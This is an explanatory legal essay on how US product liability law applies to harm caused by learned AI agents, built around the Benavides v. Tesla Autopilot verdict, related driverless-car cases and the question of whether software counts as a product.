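# How product liability law would assign fault for harm caused by learned AI agents

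## How a product liability claim works and what a learned agent is

Product liability law lets someone injured by a product recover money from the companies that made or sold it. In the United States it is mainly state law, developed mostly by judges, so the rules vary by state. They developed around products such as cars, glass bottles and power tools, whose makers could compare the finished product with its design. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, has no such design for its behaviour. The company that trains it, called the developer, adjusts a neural network until its outputs match examples or earn high scores, and the developer's engineers often cannot explain a particular action afterwards. When a driving system or chatbot of this kind injures someone, a court still has to decide whether the product was defective, whether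 the defect caused the injury and who pays what share.

### What the plaintiff must prove

The plaintiff, the injured person who sues, must prove five things, each to the civil standard of more likely than not. First, the thing that caused the harm must count as a product, and whether software does is unsettled. Second, it must have had a defect when it left the seller. Third, the defect must be a factual cause of the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without it (but-for causation). Fourth, the defect must be a proximate cause, meaning that it is connected closely enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. Courts usually judge this by whether the harm was foreseeable. Fifth, the plaintiff must have suffered a kind of injury that the law compensates. The Congressional Research Service's overview, *Products Liability*, reduces most of this to two requirements: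 a defective product sold by the defendant, and an injury that the defect proximately caused.

A product can hurt someone while working as it should. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of Thomas Jenner, who drove into a bicycle shop in a car that nobody had reason to think was faulty. In a case like this, any claim the shop's owners have is against the driver. When software does the driving, it is much harder to distinguish bad driving from a defect in the car.

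Plaintiffs can sue in negligence or strict liability, and they often do both. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, even if the company took every possible care.

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces both rules to earlier technologies. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could generally sue only a party they had a contract with, usually the dealer. *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York decision, removed that bar, so even a pedestrian could sue a car's manufacturer for negligence. Mass production then made negligence hard to prove, because the evidence of carelessness was inside a factory the victim had never seen. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this argument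 in a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler and proposed liability without proof of fault. Negligence is even harder to prove when the manufacturer does not fully understand the product either.

### The Restatements and why judges follow them

Traynor's position spread through a Restatement, a book published by the American Law Institute, a private organisation, that sets out judge-made law as numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute (2025) describes Restatements as addressed mainly to courts and as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". The words "might appropriately be stated" leave room for reform, and the drafters of Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts used it. Under that section, published in 1965, anyone in the business of selling a product who sells it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous"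 to the user is liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller took care and had no contract with the victim. Green (2009) writes in *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* that this rule had little case law behind it, only some decisions about contaminated food and a couple of very recent cases. The great majority of states still adopted it, according to CALI's coursebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

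Restatements are not law by themselves. A rule in one becomes law in a state only when that state's courts or legislature adopt it, and they may adopt all, part or none of it. Judges still rely on Restatements heavily, and the American Law Institute had counted more than 210,000 judicial citations by July 2019. In *Relying on Restatements*, Balganesh (2022) attributes this to their useful content and their resemblance to legislation. The main rules are carefully worded and set in bold type in numbered sections, and courts parse them as they would a statute. Balganesh thinks this distorts the common law, because the rules only summarize judicial opinions. In 2015, Justice Antonin Scalia called modern Restatements "of questionable value".

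In 2024, the American Law Institute announced a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project will produce Principles, which are meant chiefly for legislatures and agencies, rather than a Restatement, because its reporter, Mark Geistfeld, judged that there were too few decided cases to restate.

### The three kinds of defect

In 1998 the American Law Institute published the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. According to the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* catalogue entry, it "supersedes" Section 402A. It divides defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in one unit or batch, such as a hairline crack in a single bottle. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, which every unit shares. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would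 have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The third category, failure to warn, has the same test, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

The choice of category can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which the CALI chapter reprints, the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck came apart and the truck struck two parked cars. The driver said the axle had failed and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. A jury sided with the driver, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from the maker's specifications. The court added that under Texas law a malfunction alone is generally not enough; the plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out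 other causes. An expert can measure axle bolts against their specifications. A developer can set performance targets for a neural network that drives a vehicle, but has no specification of the correct action in every situation on the road.

### Why design-defect law resembles negligence

In a design case, every unit matches the plan, and the dispute is about whether the plan was good enough. Showing that the product could have been safer proves little. Green observes that engineers can almost always make a durable product a bit safer, and that cars built like tanks would prevent nearly all of the roughly 40,000 road deaths the United States then suffered each year. Under the risk-utility test, the jury therefore compares the harm an alternative design would prevent with the added expense or loss of usefulness.

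Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, has the same form. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. Put the extra cost of the alternative design in place of B, and the expected harm that it would avert in place of P × L, and the design test follows. Green writes that the Third Restatement's standard "reflects a negligence balancing". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes the tests for design and warning defects as quite close to negligence in content. Some difference survives, since the jury is judging the design and the plaintiff need not show that any engineer was careless in arriving at it.

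Sharkey attributes the shift to the weaker case for strict liability when a product leaves the factory exactly as its maker intended. Most courts now apply some form of risk-utility balancing to designs, though Sharkey says few have adopted the Third Restatement's requirement that the plaintiff produce an alternative design. Some states also keep the older consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use.

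Scholars still disagree about how Section 402A was meant to apply to designs. George Priest claimed in 1989 that its drafters had only manufacturing defects in mind. Green thinks they judged products by their performance and did not sort defects by source. On this view, a gun that fires with the trigger untouched is defective, and nobody needs to find out whether a bad part or a bad design was responsible. Green concedes that no one in 1965 expected the section to settle how much safety to build into a car. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article summarised on the American Law Institute's project page, makes a related criticism of the Third Restatement, that by defining malfunctions as departures from the maker's intent, it discarded the consumer expectations test as redundant. The dispute matters for AI because a plaintiff who may rely on bad performance does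 not need to explain a network's inner workings, whereas one who must identify the flaw in the design may well need to.

### How training produces a policy

Older driving systems used separate programs to perceive the road, predict what others would do, plan a path and control the vehicle. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to end-to-end systems, in which one trainable model turns sensor readings into driving actions. Tesla made this change and scrapped its old code. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the older, modular approach had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

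The product of such training is a learned policy: a rule for choosing actions that came out of training a neural network and that no programmer wrote. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines as learning a policy by matching an expert's actions. Engineers collect recordings of human driving and pair each moment's sensor readings, s, with what the driver did, a. The network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ, and π(s; θ) stands for the action that the network produces from readings s. Training looks for weights that make the following sum small:

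Σ ℓ( π(s; θ), a )

The sum runs over all the recorded moments, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the network's action and the driver's. The computer starts with more or less arbitrary weights, runs a batch of recordings through the network and adds up the penalties. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the total, shifts each weight slightly that way and repeats the process many times.

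Programmers write the code that trains the network and the code that runs it. The code that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, and would be the same if the weights made the car steer into a wall. It contains no instruction to brake for pedestrians. If the car does brake, that results from the combined effect of a great many weights, none of which has to correspond to "person" or "brake".

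Engineers still decide which recordings to use, what to penalise and when the system is ready, and these decisions leave records. Xu and colleagues set out a rule for picking training scenes that scores each scene by a weighted sum of how dangerous it is, how uncertain the current model is about it and how much it differs from the existing data. They also recommend keeping records that link each model version to its training data, so that engineers can trace a change in performance to the scenes they added or removed.

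The survey lists several limits of imitation. Demonstrations are expensive and include poor driving, and they contain few dangerous events because such events are rare. A small error can also put the car in a position that no human driver in the data was ever in, where its next action is less reliable, so errors compound. Developers train language-model agents differently. They start with much of the text on the internet, then refine the agents with further data and with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens those that score well. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that the behaviour of these agents can change when a user rephrases the same request.

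### Three kinds of opacity

People call such systems black boxes, and Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three problems that the phrase covers. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, where a judge, juror or lawyer can inspect the material but cannot read it. The third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, and it would remain even if the first two were solved.

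Courts have long dealt with secrecy through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and with technical difficulty through expert witnesses. Neither is enough when the maker has no explanation to give. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". This had not changed much by September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described whole divisions within AI companies that work to interpret what the companies have built. Some end-to-end driving systems, however, keep separate stages for perception, prediction and planning inside the trained network, which Xu and colleagues note makes them somewhat easier to interpret.

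Commentators disagree about whether any of this should trouble a court. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about highly automated vehicles, predicted costly contests over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is probably overblown for negligence claims about self-driving cars, because courts can look at a manufacturer's policies, release decisions and overall fatality rates. Courts already decide cases about human error without a neuroscientific account of the defendant's brain. This argument is persuasive on whether a company behaved reasonably, but less so on causation, where the plaintiff must connect a particular failing to a particular injury. Ramakrishnan accepts that the worry has somewhat more force there.

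### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by how the human and the machine split the work. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in whenever necessary. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, needs no driver within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it is designed for, and must bring itself to a safe state if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would be able to drive anywhere a person could.

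A driving automation level describes who is responsible for which part of the driving, not how well the system drives or how engineers built it. Both Level 2 and Level 4 features can use a learned policy.

### The delivery van

Suppose a Level 4 delivery van is driving along a road at dusk with nobody on board. A single network controls its steering and speed, and the network's developer trained it on recorded human driving. A second company, the deployer, operates the van in its delivery business. The van hits and badly injures a woman who is crossing the road, pushing a bicycle loaded with bags. The logs survive, including the sensor recordings, the network's outputs and the version of the software that was running.

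## What the driver-assistance crash cases have decided

Most court decisions about driving software concern Level 2 cars, in which a human was supposed to be watching the road. In the most important, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that Tesla was partly responsible for a young woman's death, even though the driver admitted that he had been reaching for his phone. Like the woman in the delivery van example, the victims were outside the vehicle and had never chosen to rely on it. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

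### The crash on Card Sound Road

The crash happened on the night of 25 April 2019 on a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was a few miles from home in his 2019 Tesla Model S, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Autopilot's two main features were traffic-aware cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in the centre of its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

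On a road of this type, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while the car continued to steer itself. Just over a minute before the crash, the display showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light, through a T-junction and into the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

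The car's data show that it detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle. It did not warn McGee about any of them or brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both operate at up to 90 mph. In one detection, the stop sign was 61 metres ahead, which a car at 62 mph covers in about 2.2 seconds. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact without giving a cause.

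McGee had a long record of inattention. Autopilot monitored drivers by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel, and after three warnings it locked them out for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 of these lockouts in the three months he owned the car. He got round them by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On average he had Autopilot running again two and a half minutes after a lockout, and he used it for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time. On the day of the crash he had already had one lockout and was one chime away from another.

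His testimony helped both sides. He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and control the car at all times, and said nothing would have prevented him from stopping if he had looked up. But he also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and had believed it would stop for a parked car.

### The alleged defects

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled with them separately. The plaintiffs' case depended on two expert witnesses: Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Tesla asked Bloom to exclude both experts as unreliable and to grant summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. Her ruling of 26 June 2025 therefore decided which questions a jury could consider, but not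 whether the experts were right.

One alleged defect was that Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road at all. Tesla told owners in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road had cross traffic, sharp curves, cyclists and pedestrians. The car could identify the class of road from GPS. Tesla's expert accepted that the company could have confined Autopilot to its operational design domain, a restriction called geofencing. General Motors already geofenced its Super Cruise system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. Tesla replied that under SAE's guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features.

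The plaintiffs also attacked how Tesla monitored drivers. The NTSB had called steering-wheel force a "poor surrogate" for attention. McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the system registered him as engaged while he felt around for his phone. Tesla thought this made the monitoring irrelevant to the crash, but Bloom thought it was "precisely the problem". Cummings argued that a camera pointed at his face would have detected that he was not looking at the road. Moore argued that each lockout should have suspended Autopilot for a week, a policy Tesla has since adopted.

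The most technical complaint was that the car detected the hazards and did nothing about them. Neither expert could fully explain why. Moore thought the likely reasons included the angle of the Tahoe, visual noise, the lighting and the car's speed. Cummings could not say how Tesla should have designed the system and suggested that this was a question for its engineers. Tesla argued that this made her opinion unreliable. Bloom disagreed because the Florida Supreme Court had decided in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff can prove a design defect through the consumer expectations test without offering a reasonable alternative design. Cummings could therefore testify that the car had performed less safely than an ordinary buyer would expect, even if she did not know the cause.

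Tesla's publicity was the main evidence of what buyers expected. In a commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the radar would let the car brake for any dense object in its path, even if the vision system could not recognise it, and gave "an alien spaceship" as an example.

Tesla answered that it had designed the collision warning and the emergency braking for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided this crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which the cars approached the back of a dummy vehicle at 25 mph, because they had too little in common with the crash. She admitted the night-time tests, in which cars approached the side of a Tahoe at about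 60 mph. In the most elaborate of these, a robot drove and Harrington's team recreated the stop sign and the flashing light. All the test cars had their driver-assistance features switched off. The two sides disputed how much of Autopilot McGee had overridden with the accelerator, and therefore whether the test cars matched his.

### The failure-to-warn claim

A manufacturer does not have to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which the product's name and Musk's statements could have hidden from a reasonable buyer. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

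The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but these did not mention death or injury, so under Florida law they were closer to instructions than to warnings. McGee had never read the owner's manual, which described the dangers at length and apparently clearly. In Florida this usually defeats a claim, since a better-worded warning would not have reached him either. But the plaintiffs also said that Tesla had made the warnings hard to find by putting them in an electronic manual that drivers had to open on the touchscreen. A maker cannot use a driver's failure to read a warning as a defence if nobody reads it because of where the maker put it. Bloom left the question of placement to the jury.

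### The claims and opinions that failed

Bloom did exclude some of the plaintiffs' evidence, including Moore's opinion that Tesla had trained its customers badly, since he could not say what training they should have had. She also excluded his opinion that releasing "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained what Tesla meant by the word or how releasing such software increased the risk. Experts could rely on their experience without a formal study, but they had to explain how that experience led to their conclusions.

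Two of the four legal claims also failed, including the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do. That claim requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither victim had. Bystanders will nearly always fail to meet this requirement, however misleading a company's advertising has been.

The other failed claim alleged a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the version Tesla intended. They argued instead that mistakes in developing AI software might prove to be manufacturing defects, and asked Bloom to delay ruling because experts had not yet settled how to classify them. She called this argument "specious" and held that new and complicated technology did not relieve the plaintiffs of their burden of proof. Her reasoning would apply to most learned policies, because developers normally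 copy the same weights onto every vehicle, so a network that behaves badly does so in all of them.

### How causation survived

Bloom wrote that Florida law required the plaintiffs to show that the injury would not have occurred but for the defect. To get past summary judgment, they needed evidence that Tesla's conduct was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the result. A mere possibility is not enough, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant.

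The experts' concessions seemed to put the case close to that line. Moore agreed that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. He also agreed that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Cummings accepted that it would be "speculative" to say whether McGee would have had his phone in his hand if Autopilot had been unavailable. She knew of no specific study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other people.

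Bloom still found enough evidence for a jury, and most of it was about McGee. Without Autosteer, he would have had to steer or drift out of his lane, so he would probably have paid more attention to the road. A one-week suspension might have been in force that day, or the prospect of losing Autopilot for a week might have made him more careful. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all his later lockouts, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom found this persuasive, but she held that the experts did not need certainty and that the jury should weigh the objection.

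This evidence was not strong. McGee could incur lockouts only while Autopilot was on, so his record did not show whether he drove more carefully without it. Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers respond to suspensions consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, and Bloom agreed with Tesla that it could hardly be called an empirical study. But jurors have some idea of how people behave when a machine seems to be doing their job, and that helped the plaintiffs. Federal investigators had also warned about this effect, and Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse for months.

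It also "wasn't clear" to Cummings whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. The plaintiffs blamed this uncertainty on the "opaque" relationship between systems that ran on complex algorithms. Their design claim survived anyway. Bloom's ruling on causation relied mainly on McGee's complacency and on Tesla's decision to let Autopilot operate where it was unlikely to work well, and neither point required knowing why the brakes had stayed off.

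Tesla also argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, given what he had admitted. Bloom replied that an injury can have several proximate causes and that a defect need not be the main one. The plaintiffs could therefore accept that McGee drove negligently and still argue that Tesla's design encouraged him to do so. The woman hit by the delivery van cannot use this argument, because the van had no driver to become complacent. She would have to link the defect to the van's own behaviour.

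### The verdict

The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). It assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee. Expert Institute, which supplies expert witnesses to lawyers, gives the compensatory damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its own share:

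0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The total was about $243 million. Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court had refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot, finding that the system was state of the art and complied with industry standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision. The *Banner* plaintiff was at an earlier stage and had less evidence, she wrote, whereas this record showed that Tesla had been warned about the danger and had the means to fix it. A jury could find that Tesla had left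 Autopilot without geographic limits to develop its product and increase its profits.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

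### The arguments against the verdict

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, gives the case number as 26-10858. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla.

In the motion that Bloom denied, Tesla's main argument about defect was that the jury had punished it for selling a normal car (Tesla, 2025). More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and Tesla said that only one, the Cadillac CT6, used geofencing. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so General Motors had a particular reason to limit the system to certain roads. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Florida law tells jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, and Tesla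 argued that an ordinary buyer could not have expected a car to do what no other car could do.

This answers the complaint about braking well but is less convincing on geofencing, because Tesla's own expert and the Cadillac both showed that the technology existed. In Florida, compliance with industry standards is evidence that a product was not defective, but not proof. If most carmakers leave out a cheap precaution, a jury may decide that they are wrong to do so. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies have asked the Eleventh Circuit to reject this idea, which they describe as a duty to adopt non-standard features.

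Tesla also argued that the car's "detections" of the Tahoe came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and could not steer or brake. It said that connecting those detections to the brakes would have made the car stop for phantom obstacles and caused other crashes. If Tesla is right, the plaintiffs' video evidence showed what its software could recognise, but not that the braking system had received the information and failed to act on it.

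On causation, Tesla repeated that McGee had been pressing the accelerator and that no design change would have altered his behaviour. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that carmakers will stop introducing such features if juries can hold them liable for this. Before trial, the plaintiffs argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They said that McGee's reliance on Autopilot could relieve Tesla of all responsibility only if it was bizarre or extraordinary, and 23 recorded lockouts suggest that it was neither.

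In its motion, Tesla first asked Bloom to cancel the punitive damages, arguing that its conduct had come nowhere near Florida's standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) takes the same position on appeal and notes that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. If some punitive award is allowed, its size depends on how Florida's cap, generally three times the compensatory award, is applied. Tesla applies the cap to its own share, which gives a limit of about $128 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million and the $200 million award would stand. Tesla also argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its share of the compensatory award.

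The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply the cap, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarised a report by Electrek. Florida's legislators considered a broader change in Senator Tom Leek's Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them. The bill died in committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek can introduce it again.

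### Other Tesla trials and settlements

Tesla had won its earlier trials. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on. Tesla pointed out that its manual told drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used much the same fact against the company, arguing that if Tesla knew where Autopilot was unsafe, it should have switched it off there. That case also involved harm to pedestrians, who had never received a warning and were therefore more sympathetic than a driver who had ignored one.

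The second California trial concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway near Los Angeles at about 65 mph and hit a tree. His passengers were badly injured. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had suddenly turned the wheel too far, and they relied on a 2017 internal Tesla analysis that discussed incorrect steering commands. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking, that nobody could be sure Autopilot was on, and that its engineers had built in limits to prevent such a turn. In October 2023, the jury found 9–3 that the car had no manufacturing defect.

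Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered out of the lane because of its limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024, just before the trial. It also settled the Mendoza case, about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine in California, and a case about a pedestrian's death in Arizona. Settlements do not set precedents, and companies have good reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose.

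How far the driver pressed the accelerator can matter a great deal in these disputes. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas, investigators found that the pedal had been fully pressed, which makes it much harder to blame the software. McGee had pressed his by no more than 20 per cent. Both sides agreed that Autopilot remained engaged at that level, but they disagreed about which of its functions were still working.

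### Cars without a driver

Driverless-car companies cannot use the defence that Tesla has relied on most. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her in 2024.

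The other driver clearly caused the first impact, but the dragging resulted from a separate decision by the taxi's software, with no human in the car to share the blame. A trial could have tested whether a plaintiff must explain such a mistake or only show that it happened. Cruise's engineers could, however, explain in ordinary language that the system had misjudged where the woman was and then followed its routine for pulling over after a minor collision.

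Some claims against driverless-car companies have little to do with the driving. In 2025 a cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, sued Waymo after a passenger in one of its stopped taxis opened a door into her path in San Francisco. Her complaint concerns where the car stopped and the system that is supposed to warn passengers about approaching cyclists.

### How much of the 2019 Autopilot was trained

Bloom's order does not separate the trained parts of Autopilot from those that programmers wrote, but the evidence in it suggests that Autopilot had both. The object-recognition system was at least partly trained. Cummings relied on a statement that only barriers on or near highways "will be labeled for the computer vision system to recognize". Labelling is a standard step in training, where people mark objects in recorded images so that the network can learn to find similar ones. Musk had also acknowledged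 that Tesla used data from its customers' cars to improve Autopilot.

Many of the disputed features look like ordinary written rules. Autopilot held the car to 45 mph on certain roads, locked the driver out after three warnings, and would not start with a door open or a seatbelt unfastened. Tesla said the emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane. That is also a limit engineers chose, though they may have imposed it through code, training data or both. Tesla later adopted an end-to-end system, which no longer clearly separates recognising an obstacle from deciding what to do about it.

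Jurors have therefore mostly been able to judge the alleged defects without looking inside a neural network. In *Benavides*, they could use manuals, logs, rival cars and common sense to assess where Autopilot operated, how it monitored McGee and what Tesla told buyers. Even Cummings's point about labelling concerned which data Tesla's staff chose to prepare. She argued that Tesla allowed Autopilot on roads where it had not taught the system to recognise the obstacles, and a juror can follow that argument without knowing anything about the network's weights.

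The failure to brake is a partial exception. The plaintiffs asked the jury to fault the car's behavior, though their experts could not trace its cause. Bloom allowed this theory because of the consumer expectations test, so it might have failed in a state that requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design. The verdict does not establish that the theory would have succeeded alone, because the jury also heard about geofencing, driver monitoring, warnings and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Tesla says the evidence about the data prejudiced the jurors.

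The Lee case came closer to a dispute about a machine's own decision, because the plaintiffs blamed a single steering command. They lost, but it is hard to say how much the lack of a technical explanation mattered, because there were doubts about whether Autopilot was on. Huang's case would have been a better test. Investigators had established that Autopilot steered the car towards the barrier, and his family could have asked a jury whether that was a defect, but the case was settled first.

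## Whether an AI agent is a product and which harms count

Strict product liability covers only products, so a plaintiff who sues over an AI agent can lose that claim before the court considers whether the agent was defective. The delivery van is fairly easy to classify because a vehicle is a product and its software comes as part of it. Chatbots and other agents that people reach through an app or a website are harder to classify, and courts have disagreed about them. In California, the judge decides whether something is a product as a question of law, often before the parties have exchanged much evidence. A plaintiff who loses on that question can still sue for negligence, but must then prove that the company was careless.

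Product liability also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly injury to people and damage to their property. Many losses a software agent can cause are purely financial, and those usually fall under contract law rather than tort law.

### Software as a service or as speech

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if people distribute and use them in much the same way, but services do not. In a preliminary ruling in *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court explained that judges created strict liability because injured people had no contract with the manufacturer and had difficulty proving negligence. These problems are smaller for services because the customer usually deals directly with the provider, who adapts the work to that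 customer. This reasoning applies much better to a programmer who writes accounting software for one business than to a company that distributes a single app to millions of strangers.

Courts also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people became ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the book's paper might be a product but the information in it was not. The court distinguished navigational charts, which could support a product liability claim. It added in passing that software that failed to produce the result it was designed for might be like a faulty chart. Other courts rejected claims blaming violent video games or Dungeons & Dragons for deaths, because the alleged harm came from ideas.

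Both objections weakened when plaintiffs began to complain about how an app worked instead of what it displayed. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed the deaths of their two sons on a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit called Snapchat a product with a defect and let the case go ahead, though Kuhl pointed out that nobody had asked the court to decide whether product liability applied. A Florida trial court did decide that question in 2022, in a suit over a Lyft driver who hit someone. It held that Lyft's app was a product because the plaintiff claimed the app had distracted the driver and did not object to any idea it expressed.

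Courts still disagree about whether an app is a product. The SCOCAblog article *The platform is the product* reports that two California courts decided Uber mainly provided a transport service, while a federal court applying California law found that its app was a product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become obsessed with chatbots that played fictional characters and that he had told them about his suicidal thoughts. The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando to dismiss the case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, one of its arguments was that the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

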